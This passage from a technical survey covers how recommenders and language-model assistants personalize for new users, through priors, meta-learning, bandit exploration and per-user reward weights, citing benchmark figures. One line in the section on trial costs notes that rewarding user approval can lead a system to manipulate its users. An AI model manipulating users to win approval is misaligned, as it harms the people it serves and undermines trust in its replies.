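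A continuous prior gives every item an average, a spread and a correlation with every other item, instead of dividing users into types. Zhao and Wang (2016), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Two-Stage Recommendation for Cold-Start Collaborative Filtering*, work out how to update this prior when ratings follow a multivariate normal distribution. Suppose westerns and thrillers both average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and their ratings have a correlation of 0.6. If a new user gives a western a 5, which is 2 above average, the expected rating for the thriller rises by 0.6 × 2 to 4.2, and its variance falls from 1 to 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. With a correlation of −0.6, the expected rating would fall to 1.8 but the variance would still fall to 0.64, so a negative correlation is as informative as a positive one of the same size. Zhao and Wang also show that, under simplifying assumptions, their update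 becomes the method of weighting ratings by correlations that GroupLens used on Usenet.

Data from similar users can also fill gaps in a user's profile. *CoPersona* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the profile into aspects such as favorite genre and critical tone, and labels how much evidence supports each one. Where the evidence is weak, the method relies more on people who resemble the user in other respects, shrinking its estimates toward similar people instead of toward everyone. It treats missing evidence as unknown, so it doesn't assume that a user who has never joked with the assistant dislikes jokes. In tests on writing Amazon book reviews in a user's style, its reviews overlapped more with the user's real ones than the other methods' reviews did.

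### Learning where to start

Meta-learning doesn't describe the population at all. It searches for a starting point from which a model can adapt quickly to almost anyone. Lee, Im and colleagues (2019), in *MeLU*, apply this to a neural network that predicts ratings from facts about the user, such as age and occupation, and about the item, such as genre and director. Training repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of existing users and divide each person's ratings into two sets.
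2. For each user, copy the shared network and adjust the copy's later layers to fit the first set.
3. Check how well each adjusted copy predicts the second set.
4. Change the shared network so that its adjusted copies would have predicted better.

For a new user, the program only has to adjust a copy to their few ratings. When Lee and colleagues tested this on new MovieLens users, the mean absolute error was 0.79 after one adjustment, compared with 1.07 for each of two other models. Five adjustments were barely better than one. But the other models worked from descriptions of users and items and did not adapt to the new user's own ratings, so some of the improvement may come from having those ratings.

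Yu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Personalized Adaptive Meta Learning for Cold-start User Preference Prediction*, make a fairer comparison between MeLU and an ordinary network trained on everyone and then fine-tuned on the newcomer's ratings. On MovieLens, the ordinary network had a lower mean squared error than MeLU, 1.31 against 1.45, though MeLU ranked the films slightly better. On book ratings, MeLU had the lower error, 4.02 against 4.52. MeLU's special training therefore helps on some data and not on others. *Diverse Preference Augmentation with Multiple Domains for Cold-start Recommendations* (2022) reports that MeLU did badly on a sparse set of CD ratings, possibly because it fitted the few ratings too closely.

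MeLU can also choose which films to ask about. It scores each film by how strongly a rating would change the network, multiplied by the film's popularity, much as Rashid and colleagues had multiplied entropy by popularity. Lee and colleagues tested this on 84 people, who were each shown 20 films. Those shown MeLU's choices could rate only 5.3 of them on average, while those shown the most popular films could rate 10.9. But the MeLU group gave the films recommended afterwards an average rating of 4.29, compared with 3.94 in the popular-film group. Each participant rated only three or four recommended films, so the evidence is thin, but it suggests that a few informative answers can improve recommendations more than a larger number of answers about popular films.

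A single starting point is still a compromise among users. The survey *Deep Meta-learning in Recommendation Systems* (2022) describes a later method that keeps several starting points and gives each new user the one that works best after adjusting to their first ratings. This brings back something like a mixture of types. Other methods tailor the starting point to the user's profile or preferences.

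All of these priors require data from earlier users. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) proposes avoiding this requirement by having a language model estimate how a user is likely to trade off attributes, such as price and quality, from whatever the system knows about that person. How good such a prior is depends on how well the model represents differences between people. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) bases its conclusion on a comparison of four models with survey data from 90 societies. If a model makes societies look more alike than they are, a prior built from it may pull estimates of users' preferences too far toward a common average.

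### What age, gender and country add

A service often knows a user's country, and sometimes age or gender, before it asks anything. It can then replace the general 70/30 split with the split in that user's group. Suppose half of all users live in a country where 80 percent are type A, and the other half in one where 60 percent are. Knowing the country provides only about 0.03 bits of information, roughly a fifth of what the single question provided, because both countries contain plenty of people of each type.

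Real surveys also find wide variation within countries. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and chose among four replies to each. The replies differed on two scales, one running from religion and tradition to reason and social change, and the other from economic and physical security to personal autonomy. In all five countries the typical person was near the middle on both scales, but a substantial share fell into each of the four combinations.

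*From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026) examines people's views of language models as emotional support. Country accounted for 4.2 to 6.1 percent of the variation in these views, depending on the measure. The paper concludes that demographics matter more than country. This may be true, but the low figure for country can't establish it, because the remaining variation also includes differences between people of the same age, religion and marital status.

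Sorensen and colleagues trained a model to predict people's ratings from different kinds of information about them, and found that past ratings helped much more than demographics. A full list of demographic details generally gave a small and statistically insignificant improvement over knowing nothing about the person. The number of past ratings available ranged from two to nearly everything the person had rated, so this was not a test of a short interview. Demographics did help on the survey of political opinions, where political affiliation was highly predictive. But political affiliation is closer to an answer about values than to a fact like age, so this result is weak support for guessing values from demographics. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work with a similar pattern, in which political ideology had the most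 influence on a model's imitation of different people and gender the least.

Demographic details can also change a model's output without making it more accurate. *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (2026) tested whether such details help a language model predict where a person will go next. The details changed the predictions but did not detectably improve them, however much travel history the model had. With no history, accuracy was 2.6 percent without the details and 2.4 percent with them. Both figures are barely above chance, so the task may have been too hard for any prior assumption about the person to help.

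In a live test of comment recommendations, by contrast, a gender-based prior from a language model increased clicks in some groups. *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (2026) compared it with a prior that favored no comment over another. Clicks rose by about 14 percent among males aged 17 and under, and the gains were mostly among males. The same prior could help one age and gender group and hurt another, which an overall average would have hidden.

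### The charge of stereotyping

Treating people as typical members of their group is stereotyping. One objection to it is about accuracy, since a group average hides the differences within the group, which are usually larger than the differences between groups. Lee and colleagues give the example of two unemployed men in their twenties, one of whom watches science fiction and the other horror. A system that relied on their profiles would offer them much the same films.

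The other objection would hold even if the guesses were fairly accurate. Sorensen and colleagues point out that people don't choose many of their demographic traits, such as their country of birth, but can at least partly choose their values. They suggest that representing people by values they endorse may be easier to justify than representing them by groups they never chose to join. But they also warn that an inferred value profile is itself a guess, that people may not want their values exposed, and that different values can explain the same ratings.

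Demographics can still reasonably serve as a weak first guess. Using them takes none of the user's time, and in Sorensen and colleagues' tests the best predictions generally came from combining them with a value profile. A poor guess soon loses its influence if the assistant then asks a question and gives the answer proper weight, so the harm depends largely on whether the assistant does this or relies on the guess alone.

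Language models can infer a user's identity from hints as well as direct statements, which makes their assumptions harder to control. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared the effects of names, past conversations and explicit descriptions. When the kind of cue was the same, the changes in models' answers for Black and White users had a correlation of about 0.98. When the group was the same but the kind of cue differed, the correlation was only about 0.66. Much of the apparent personalization was therefore a response to the kind of cue, which doesn't indicate what the user wants.

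Leaving demographics out doesn't make an assistant neutral either. Zhang, Milli and colleagues gave the requests from their survey to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the answers leaned toward reason and social change on one scale and toward personal autonomy on the other. The answers matched only 41 percent of the participants' preferences. The average participant was near the middle, some distance from these default replies.

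The same bias limits what a user's choices can reveal. When the models wrote four replies for a person to choose from, only 15 percent of the sets included one that reflected traditional values, so a person who wanted such a reply usually couldn't choose it. Asking a model to write four replies that represent diverse values raised this to 60 percent.

### Users with uncommon tastes

A prior based on most users works best for people who resemble them. If the assistant in the example asks nothing, its best guess is that everyone is type A, which is right for all of type A and wrong for all of type B. After one question, it is right for 80 percent of type A and 70 percent of type B. Overall accuracy rises only from 70 to 77 percent because the gains for type B, the minority, are partly offset by losses among type A.

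Users of an uncommon type also need to answer more questions. Suppose the assistant keeps asking equally informative questions until it is at least 90 percent sure of the user's type. Two yeses in a row are enough for type A, while type B takes three noes. If only 5 percent of users were type B, the assistant would start out 95 percent sure of type A and need five noes in a row to become 90 percent sure of type B. Type B users would often have to answer more than five questions, because they say yes 30 percent of the time. A very short interview may not help them at all. If 90 percent of users are type A and the interview is one question long, a user who says no still has a 72 percent chance of being type A, so the assistant would treat the user as type A whatever the answer.

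A learned starting point has the same problem. Suppose type A users want replies of 100 words, type B users want 300, and one adjustment closes half the gap. The starting point with the lowest average squared error is 160 words. After the adjustment, type A users get 130 words, which is 30 too many, and type B users get 230, which is 70 too few. Yu and colleagues prove that, in a simple two-group case like this one, the larger group never ends up with the larger error.

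Their measurements suggest the same thing, though less clearly. MeLU's squared error on MovieLens was 1.41 for users with common profiles and 1.51 for the rest, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.071). The groups were based on features such as age and occupation, and someone with an unusual profile may have ordinary tastes. When Yu and colleagues let the size of the adjustment vary from user to user, one version of their method reduced the errors to 1.19 and 1.24.

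The gap is much larger when researchers group people by taste. In *Fighting Mainstream Bias in Recommender Systems via Local Fine Tuning*, Zhu and Caverlee (2022) divided MovieLens users into five equal groups by how closely their viewing resembled other people's. They scored the top 20 recommendations for each user using NDCG, a measure that gives more credit for liked films near the top of the list and equals 1 for a perfect ranking.

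| How mainstream the user's taste is | Average NDCG |
|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0.21 |
| Second fifth | 0.26 |
| Middle fifth | 0.28 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.34 |
| Highest fifth | 0.48 |

The top fifth of users also got more than twice the score of the bottom fifth under three other measures of how mainstream a user is. These users already had viewing histories, so the disadvantage can last well beyond the first few answers.

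*Leave No User Behind* (Li, Urbano and Hanjalic, 2021) gives two reasons why recommender systems work less well for users with unusual tastes. The system finds few similar people to learn from, and the many consistent ratings from mainstream users dominate its training. Getting more answers from an unusual user does not fully solve either problem.

Kowald, Schedl and Lex (2019), in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation*, found that the Last.fm listeners whose tastes were furthest from the mainstream got significantly worse recommendations than others. But *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024) reports that one group of listeners outside the mainstream got more accurate recommendations than mainstream listeners did, while another got the least accurate of all. This may be because some uncommon tastes are shared by enough people, or are regular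 enough, for a system to learn them.

Zhu and Caverlee's remedy is to train a model on all users' data, then fine-tune a copy for each user on the data most informative about that person. This improved recommendations for both niche and mainstream users. But the method needs some record of the user's tastes to identify the relevant data, so it can't help before the first answers arrive.

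## Should an assistant learn by asking or by trying things out?

An assistant can also skip the interview and learn about a new user by answering in some style, seeing how the user responds, and adjusting. Each reply then has to help the user now and provide information for later replies, but the most helpful reply is often not the most informative.

Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payout rates and sees a result only from the machine they play. Playing the machine that has paid best so far is exploitation, and playing a different one to learn more about it is exploration. Regret measures what the gambler loses by not knowing the best machine from the start:

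R(T) = expected reward of the best choices over T rounds − expected reward of the choices actually made

Suppose a user approves of 80 percent of replies that lay out the options and 50 percent of replies that recommend one. Each recommendation adds 0.3 to the regret, so ten of them earn three fewer approvals, on average, than ten option lists would. An assistant that only exploits, always giving the type of reply it expects to be approved most often, may never learn that this user prefers option lists. If earlier users approved of 60 percent of recommendations and 40 percent of option lists, it starts with recommendations. Their approval rate settles near 50 percent, which is still above the 40 percent it expects from option lists, so it never tries one.

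The simplest remedy, ε-greedy, picks an option at random in a small share ε of rounds and the best-looking option the rest of the time. Its weakness is that a random pick is as likely to be an option that has already failed many times as one that has rarely been tried.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling tries each option as often as that option seems likely to be the best. For yes-or-no feedback, it models each option's approval rate as a Beta distribution with parameters α and β and an average of α / (α + β). *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) explains that a success adds 1 to α and a failure adds 1 to β. The estimate becomes more certain as α and β grow.

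Without any data, the usual start is Beta(1, 1), which treats every approval rate as equally likely. Data from earlier users allow a better start. Suppose their approval rates average 60 percent for recommendations and 40 percent for option lists, each with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Beta(3, 2) and Beta(2, 3) have those averages and spreads. The assistant then repeats three steps:

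1. For each style k, draw a random approval rate θₖ from Beta(αₖ, βₖ).
2. Reply in the style with the highest draw.
3. Add 1 to that style's α if the user approves, or to its β if not.

Here is one possible course of events for a user who approves of 20 percent of recommendations and 80 percent of option lists:

| Round | Belief: recommendation | Belief: option list | Chance of recommending | Draws | Reply | Approved? |
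|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(3, 2), average 0.60 | Beta(2, 3), average 0.40 | 76% | 0.66, 0.35 | Recommendation | No |
| 2 | Beta(3, 3), average 0.50 | Beta(2, 3), average 0.40 | 64% | 0.58, 0.41 | Recommendation | No |
| 3 | Beta(3, 4), average 0.43 | Beta(2, 3), average 0.40 | 55% | 0.37, 0.52 | Option list | Yes |
| 4 | Beta(3, 4), average 0.43 | Beta(3, 3), average 0.50 | 39% | 0.55, 0.48 | Recommendation | No |
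| 5 | Beta(3, 5), average 0.38 | Beta(3, 3), average 0.50 | 31% | 0.31, 0.62 | Option list | Yes |
| 6 | Beta(3, 5), average 0.38 | Beta(4, 3), average 0.57 | 21% | | | |

In round 4 the assistant tries a recommendation again, even though option lists already look better, because it has too little evidence to rule recommendations out. The three recommendations reduce the expected number of approvals from this user by 3 × 0.6 = 1.8.

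With a more confident prior, the assistant would have kept recommending for many more rounds despite the user's disapproval. Beta(30, 20) has the same 60 percent average as Beta(3, 2), but a standard deviation of only 7 points, so three disapprovals in a row would lower the estimate only to 57 percent.

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) gives an example with three options. The first two have been tried many times, with success rates near 60 and 40 percent. The third also averages 40 percent but has rarely been tried. Thompson sampling picks the first about 82 percent of the time, the second about 0 percent and the third about 18 percent. The second option's long record shows that it is worse than the first, but the third might still turn out to be better, so the method keeps testing it.

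### LinUCB

This version of Thompson sampling treats every question alike. A contextual bandit also considers features of the user and the situation. One such algorithm is LinUCB, which Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, developed for the front page of Yahoo. It predicts the reward of each option a as a weighted sum of the features and adds a bonus for uncertainty:

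score = xᵀθ̂ₐ + α √(xᵀAₐ⁻¹x)

Here x is the list of features, and θ̂ₐ holds the weights the algorithm has learned for the option. Aₐ is a matrix that records the situations in which the algorithm has tried the option. It begins as the identity matrix, and each trial adds xxᵀ to it. The weights are θ̂ₐ = Aₐ⁻¹bₐ, where bₐ is the sum of x times the reward over all trials of the option. The number α, unrelated to the α of the Beta distribution, sets how much the algorithm explores. LinUCB picks the option with the highest score, an optimistic estimate called an upper confidence bound.

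Suppose an assistant chooses between brief and thorough replies. It uses two features: a constant 1, and a second number that is 1 for medical questions and 0 for coding questions. So far the user has asked only about code, and has approved of seven out of eight brief replies and one out of three thorough ones. With α set to 1, the scores are:

| Next question | Brief: prediction + bonus | Thorough: prediction + bonus | Choice |
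|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.78 + 0.33 = 1.11 | 0.25 + 0.50 = 0.75 | Brief |
| First medical question | 0.78 + 1.05 = 1.83 | 0.25 + 1.12 = 1.37 | Brief |
| Second medical question, if the user disliked the first reply | 0.37 + 0.73 = 1.09 | 0.25 + 1.12 = 1.37 | Thorough |
| Coding again | 0.74 + 0.32 = 1.06 | 0.25 + 0.50 = 0.75 | Brief |

LinUCB first applies the user's preference for brief replies to medical questions too. After one failure, it switches to thorough replies for medical questions and stays brief for code. This works for users whose preferences vary by task, provided that the features distinguish the tasks.

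### The Yahoo test

Yahoo's front page highlighted one news article at a time from a pool that editors refreshed hourly. For part of the traffic in May 2009, the site chose the highlighted article at random and recorded whether the visitor clicked. Li and colleagues tuned their algorithms on one day of these records and compared them on a week of records, about 36 million events.

They replayed the records instead of running each algorithm on live visitors. At each event, the algorithm chose an article. If the visitor had seen that article, the click or non-click counted and the algorithm learned from it. Otherwise, the program skipped the event. With 20 articles in the pool, about one event in 20 would count. Because the site had chosen articles at random, the remaining events give an unbiased estimate of the clicks the algorithm would have received.

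The test imitated a site that explores on a small "learning bucket" of visitors and shows everyone else the article that currently looks best for them. The figures below are the gains in click rate among visitors outside the learning bucket, compared with ε-greedy without any information about the visitor. Some versions learned separate weights for each article, while others also had weights shared by all articles.

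| Algorithm | All data | 1% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Upper confidence bound, no visitor features | 0% | 9.7% |
| ε-greedy, separate weights | 10.8% | 2.3% |
| LinUCB, separate weights | 12.5% | 12.0% |
| ε-greedy, shared weights | 9.0% | 8.8% |
| LinUCB, shared weights | 8.4% | 20.1% |

With plenty of data, most of the gain came from using information about the visitor, and the uncertainty bonus added little. The bonus made a large difference when only 1 percent of the data was available, as did sharing weights across articles, which let the system use a click on one article to make predictions about others.

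An assistant also has little data about a new user, but its problem is only loosely similar to LinUCB's. LinUCB learned about articles from the clicks of all visitors, and described each visitor by their similarity to five groups, based on age, gender, location and past activity on Yahoo. It didn't learn about each visitor individually from their own clicks. An assistant would have to do that with far fewer responses.

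The test also showed that visitors clicked less when they were experimented on. Under ε-greedy, the click rate in the learning bucket was 17 percent lower than among the other visitors. Under LinUCB, which explores better, it was 8 percent lower.

### Adding questions to a bandit

Some systems combine asking with trying things out. *Towards Conversational Recommender Systems* (Christakopoulou, Radlinski and Hofmann, 2016) starts from the observation that people asked to suggest a restaurant can quickly work out what a stranger likes. The system it describes begins with latent factors learned from earlier users and uses bandit methods to choose its questions. After two questions, its recommendations were 25 percent better than those of a model that did not update.

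Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Conversational Contextual Bandit*, add occasional questions about topics to LinUCB, such as "Are you interested in news about basketball?" One answer informs the predictions for every article on the topic. It can also help explain why the user clicked on an article, since someone who reads about a game with LeBron James may care about the result or about the player. The system asks about the topic whose answer would reduce its error most. It follows a schedule that makes questions less frequent than recommendations. For example, if the number of questions grows with the natural logarithm of the number of recommendations, the user has answered four questions after 100 recommendations and six after 1,000. Zhang and colleagues prove a lower upper bound on regret than LinUCB has, and their method also did better than LinUCB on data from the review site Yelp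 and the Chinese news service Toutiao.

Their model treats a user's answer about a topic as a weighted average of their interest in its articles. If a user likes 90 percent of articles about basketball games and 10 percent of those about basketball shoes, and the two carry equal weight, the expected answer about basketball is 50 percent. That figure is far from the user's interest in either kind of article, so the system still has to recommend articles to learn that the user prefers the ones about games.

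A fixed schedule also ignores how much the assistant still has to learn about a particular user. *Seamlessly Unifying Attributes and Items* (2020) treats attributes to ask about and items to recommend as a single set of options, and uses Thompson sampling to choose among them at each turn. *Hierarchical Conversational Preference Elicitation with Bandit Feedback* (2022) also allows either a question or a recommendation in each round, and uses a linear prediction for both.

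### Bandits for language models

Most of the recent work on language models shows the user two answers and asks which is better. This is a dueling bandit. The usual model of the choice, named after Bradley and Terry, is

P(user picks answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u₁ − u₂))

where u₁ and u₂ are the values of the two answers to the user. If the first is worth 1 more than the second, the user picks it 73 percent of the time.

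*T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a user's choices between two answers to steer a language model without retraining it. One answer follows the current estimate of the user's taste, and the other gives extra weight to wording whose appeal to the user is uncertain. The tests covered four tastes: creative, verbose, concise and uplifting. For the concise taste, scores rose steeply over the first 20 comparisons and peaked between 40 and 60. Reversing 30 percent of the choices lowered the final score only from 0.656 to 0.649, compared with 0.451 before any learning. However, 40 comparisons are far more than a handful, and GPT-4o made the choices in place of a real user.

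An assistant that learns by trying things out learns faster if it starts from what earlier users preferred. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) simulated a tutor with six teaching styles, including rigorous proofs, worked examples and guiding questions. One after another, students asked 24 questions each and chose between two answers to each question. The score is the share of avoidable regret that a method removes, compared with showing two random styles. Learning each student from scratch removed 27 to 30 percent, and starting from a prior built on earlier students removed 44 to 48 percent. Always showing the two styles that did best in earlier tests removed only 5 to 22 percent.

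Deliberate exploration contributed little to that result. The method can show a less promising pair of styles when the choice between them would be informative. In development tests, this lowered regret by only 0.5 percent compared with always showing the two most promising styles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Showing two different answers may already provide most of the information. The prior mattered far more, though a poor one did harm. On one group of students, two methods that relied on a single population average scored 23, compared with 30 for ignoring earlier students.

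*Bridging Exploration and Persona* (Mao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) chooses from a much larger set of 400 candidate descriptions of how to respond. It draws them from each user's history, so the method doesn't suit someone entirely new. It overtook the strongest rival after about four of the ten comparisons for each request. A real user would have to read up to 20 answers to get one final answer.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models*, come closest to comparing asking with trying. Their system turns a user's sign-up answers into a starting belief, then revises it by Thompson sampling. It selects among 18 combinations of how the agent uses memory, gathers information and words its reply. After 20 learning tasks, they measured how well the length of replies suited the user:

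| Version | Fit with the user's preferred length |
|---|---|
| Agent without the system | 0.435 |
| Trying only | 0.553 |
| Sign-up answers only | 0.693 |
| Both | 0.717 |

Most of the benefit in this test came from asking. But the test favored asking, because the simulated users answered the sign-up questions correctly and their answers concerned exactly the preference being measured. Trying things out would matter more for people who inaccurately describe what they want. The system did not measurably change how often the agent completed its task.

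### What a trial can cost the user

An assistant that learns by trying things out needs no questionnaire, so nobody has to think of the right questions in advance. It can also respond to what people do instead of what they say they want. For example, a student may ask for rigorous proofs and then skip to the worked example every time. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes a bandit in speech assistants that uses implicit feedback from users to adjust music recommendations.

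When an assistant asks a question, the user knows it is collecting information and can decline to answer. Someone who gets an experimental reply usually doesn't know it is an experiment, so they can't refuse. Asking can also be quicker. In the Thompson sampling example, one question about whether the user wanted a recommendation might have spared them most of the poor replies.

Exploration sometimes gives a person a reply that the system expects to be worse than its best one. On Yahoo, this meant showing someone a less interesting headline. With an assistant, a person with chest pain could lose time on a reply in an unsuitable style, and a person deciding whether to leave a frail parent for a job in a distant city could act on advice that the assistant gave partly to see how they would react. LinUCB increases these risks because its bonus is largest in unfamiliar situations. In the example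 above, the bonus for a brief reply tripled at the first medical question.

When an assistant tries things out, the user who gets a worse answer may not be the one who benefits. A user who asks one question and leaves gains nothing from what the assistant learns. Puech and colleagues' rule accounts for this by weighting the value of information by the number of questions left in the session, and it stops exploring at the last one. Many real conversations end without warning, so an assistant would have to guess how many questions remain.

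Feedback is also sparse. Many users don't rate replies, and silence can mean satisfaction, annoyance or distraction. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on regret that shrinks with the square root of the number of responses the system can observe, so halving the limit takes four times as much feedback. The paper analyzes routing questions to different language models, but an assistant that tries out reply styles has the same shortage of feedback.

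Even a lot of approval would not prove that a reply helped the user. Puech and colleagues warn that the teaching style a student prefers may not be the one that best helps them learn. A patient may approve of a reassuring answer that leads them to put off treatment, and the assistant would record a success. Qu and colleagues found that giving the learned preference too much weight made answers less coherent and lowered their scores. Rewarding approval can also lead a system to manipulate its users, a risk discussed in a later section.

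### Limiting the trials

Defenders of exploration can reply that an assistant could vary the length of a film summary or the layout of a recipe without experimenting on medical questions. *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (Gan, Tang and Liu, 2026) applies LinUCB to choices of this kind, such as which app an agent should use to order a cappuccino. The algorithm learns the user's habit, but an explicit instruction to use another app overrides it.

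The limits have to apply before exploration starts. Jin and colleagues point out that a large penalty on a forbidden action isn't enough, because an optimistic random draw could still outweigh it. Their system removes forbidden actions first and explores only among the rest. Someone still has to decide which actions to remove, and that can depend on the user. A recipe question becomes a medical one if the user has a severe allergy. What the assistant learns from safe questions may also not apply to serious ones.

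Another reply is to show the user two answers and let them choose. The user then knows there is an alternative and can use the better answer at once. This works well for matters of style, though it doubles the reading. The dueling methods rightly count the shortcomings of both answers as regret. Showing two answers works less well for urgent questions, and people may pick the one they find more pleasant. On a moral question, it at least shows that the matter is open to dispute, provided the assistant would stand behind both answers.

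It makes sense for an assistant to ask about anything that could change the substance of serious advice, and to use trials for matters of style where a poor reply does little harm. The evidence from language models gives no strong reason to experiment more widely, since the largest gains came from sign-up answers and earlier users' data. A system can also keep learning from ordinary replies without deliberately making any of them worse, but then an early wrong guess may never be corrected.

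## How well does quick personalization work on language models?

An assistant that asks a new user a few questions can give a worse answer than if it had asked nothing. Li and colleagues found this when they ran *PrefDisco*, their test of communication preferences, on 21 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Language models generated the users for this test, 100 personas that each have a personality profile, demographic details and areas of expertise. The problems come from ten existing question sets on subjects such as medicine, mathematics and social reasoning. The test uses 100 problems from each set and pairs each problem with ten personas. For each pairing, a model picked the attributes of a reply that would matter to that persona, gave each one a preferred level and a weight, and wrote a scoring guide.

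One persona is a 70-year-old flower arranger from Hanoi who needs help with a competition problem about percentages. She has 23 preferences for this problem, including a clear sequence of steps, pictures and analogies from gardening. A plain correct solution scored 2.82 out of 5, with full marks for depth and structure and a 1 for anything to do with pictures or gardening. No preference carries more than 5.4 percent of the score's weight, so five perfect questions could cover at most 27 percent of it, and the assistant has to infer the rest.

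Each model replied under three conditions: with no information about the user, after asking up to five questions, and with the full list of the user's preferences. The simulated user answered briefly and volunteered nothing. GPT-4.1 then scored each reply, one attribute at a time.

In 61 of the 210 combinations of a model and a question set, or 29 percent, replies suited users worse after questioning than without it. Li and colleagues describe this as 29 percent of attempts, but each result is an average over many conversations, so the figure doesn't show how often a single attempt fails. On a scale where 100 means doing as well as with complete information, the best score was 40. Some of the losses were tiny, but OpenAI's o3 scored −50 on a set of logic problems. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

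The models asked fewer than 1.5 questions on average, and conversations with more questions tended to end in better-fitting replies. But asking too few questions can't be the only problem, because when the models had to ask exactly two, four or eight, more questions improved the fit on social problems and worsened it on mathematics and science.

Personalizing also made the models less accurate. They solved 65.2 percent of the problems with no information about the user, 61.8 percent with the full list of preferences and 60.1 percent after asking questions. Two-thirds of the loss came from satisfying the preferences and the rest from the conversation. Li and colleagues suspect that training has made the models rely on a few successful ways of solving a problem, so they make mistakes when a user needs a different one, such as a solution without calculus.

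### A new user as a short list of weights

The models in *PrefDisco* had no data on what earlier users wanted. Other methods learn this in advance with a reward model, a network that scores a reply by how much people are likely to prefer it. Developers usually train one reward model on everybody's choices and then train the assistant to score well on it. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, instead build each user's reward out of parts that all users share. Their method, PReF, scores reply y to request x for user u as

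rᵤ(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_J φ_J(x, y)

All users share the same functions φ, but each user has their own weights w. This is the factor model used for films, except that a network computes the numbers for a reply from its text. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 label the functions their method had learned, and the labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness".

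Fitting takes two stages. The first uses comparisons from many users to learn the shared parts together with each user's weights. The second keeps the parts fixed and finds the weights that best explain the new user's own choices. It maximizes

Σ log σ(w · d) − (β/2)‖w‖², with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

where d is the scores of the chosen reply minus the scores of the rejected one. The first term is the Bradley–Terry model from the dueling bandits, and the second is the familiar penalty on large weights. Suppose one part measures detail, β is 1, and the user picks the reply that scores 1 point higher on detail. The fitted weight is 0.40, which predicts a 60 percent chance that the user will make the same kind of choice again. After five such choices, the weight is 1.18 and the chance is 76 percent.

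PReF reduces its uncertainty about the weights by choosing the pair of replies with the largest √(dᵀH⁻¹d), where H records the comparisons so far. This is essentially the bonus in LinUCB. If the user has already made several choices about detail and none about warmth, the next two replies will differ mainly in warmth. PReF can also generate such a pair instead of searching for one. In simulations, 15 comparisons chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

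The system then has to use the user's weights to change what the assistant writes. The simplest way is to generate several replies and show the one that scores highest for this user. Another is to adjust the probabilities of the next words as the assistant writes, so that the reply tends to score higher. Shenfeld and colleagues used both methods, and neither requires retraining the language model.

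Two related methods differ mainly in which weights they allow. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use the same weighted sum but require the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. They suggest training one language model for each shared part and mixing the models according to the user's weights, but their experiments only test how well the method predicts choices. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, describe each user as a blend of a few prototype users. In one version, the blend gives the user an ideal point, and replies score higher the closer they are to it.

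### Good predictions for simulated users, small gains for real ones

All three methods do well when the users fit their assumptions. After ten comparisons from each new user, PAL predicted 91.6 percent of choices between two summaries of a Reddit post, while earlier methods predicted about 55 percent. But in this version of the data, the majority of users always preferred the longer summary and the rest always preferred the shorter one, so PAL only had to learn which length each person preferred.

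LoRe correctly predicted 93.3 percent of new simulated users' choices from nine comparisons each, compared with 86.4 percent for one reward model shared by everyone. The users came from *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025), which simulated each one with a weighted sum of ten existing reward models, exactly the form LoRe assumes. Zollo and colleagues say they do not claim that these users closely resemble people.

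To test PReF, Shenfeld and colleagues had a language model simulate 84 users with two traits each, such as preferring short replies. The figures below show how often a personalized reply beat an ordinary one. Variational Preference Learning (VPL) is an earlier method that uses a neural network to condense a user's choices into a list of numbers.

| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
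| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

Real people's choices are much harder to predict. PRISM is a collection of conversations in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries rated replies from 21 language models. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses PRISM to compare earlier methods with its own, Meta Reward Modeling. This method builds on the same weighted sum, with only two shared parts. Like MeLU, it learns a good starting point for new users, and its training emphasizes users whose preferences are hard to learn.

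The LoRe paper had tested its method on the same collection, also holding back half of the users as new ones, but the two papers report very different results. Each figure is the percentage of new users' choices that a method predicted correctly, and guessing would get 50 percent.

| Method | LoRe paper | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | 61.0% | 64.2% |
| VPL | 58.2% | 64.0% |
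| PAL | 59.0% | 61.4% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 63.1% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | | 65.2% |

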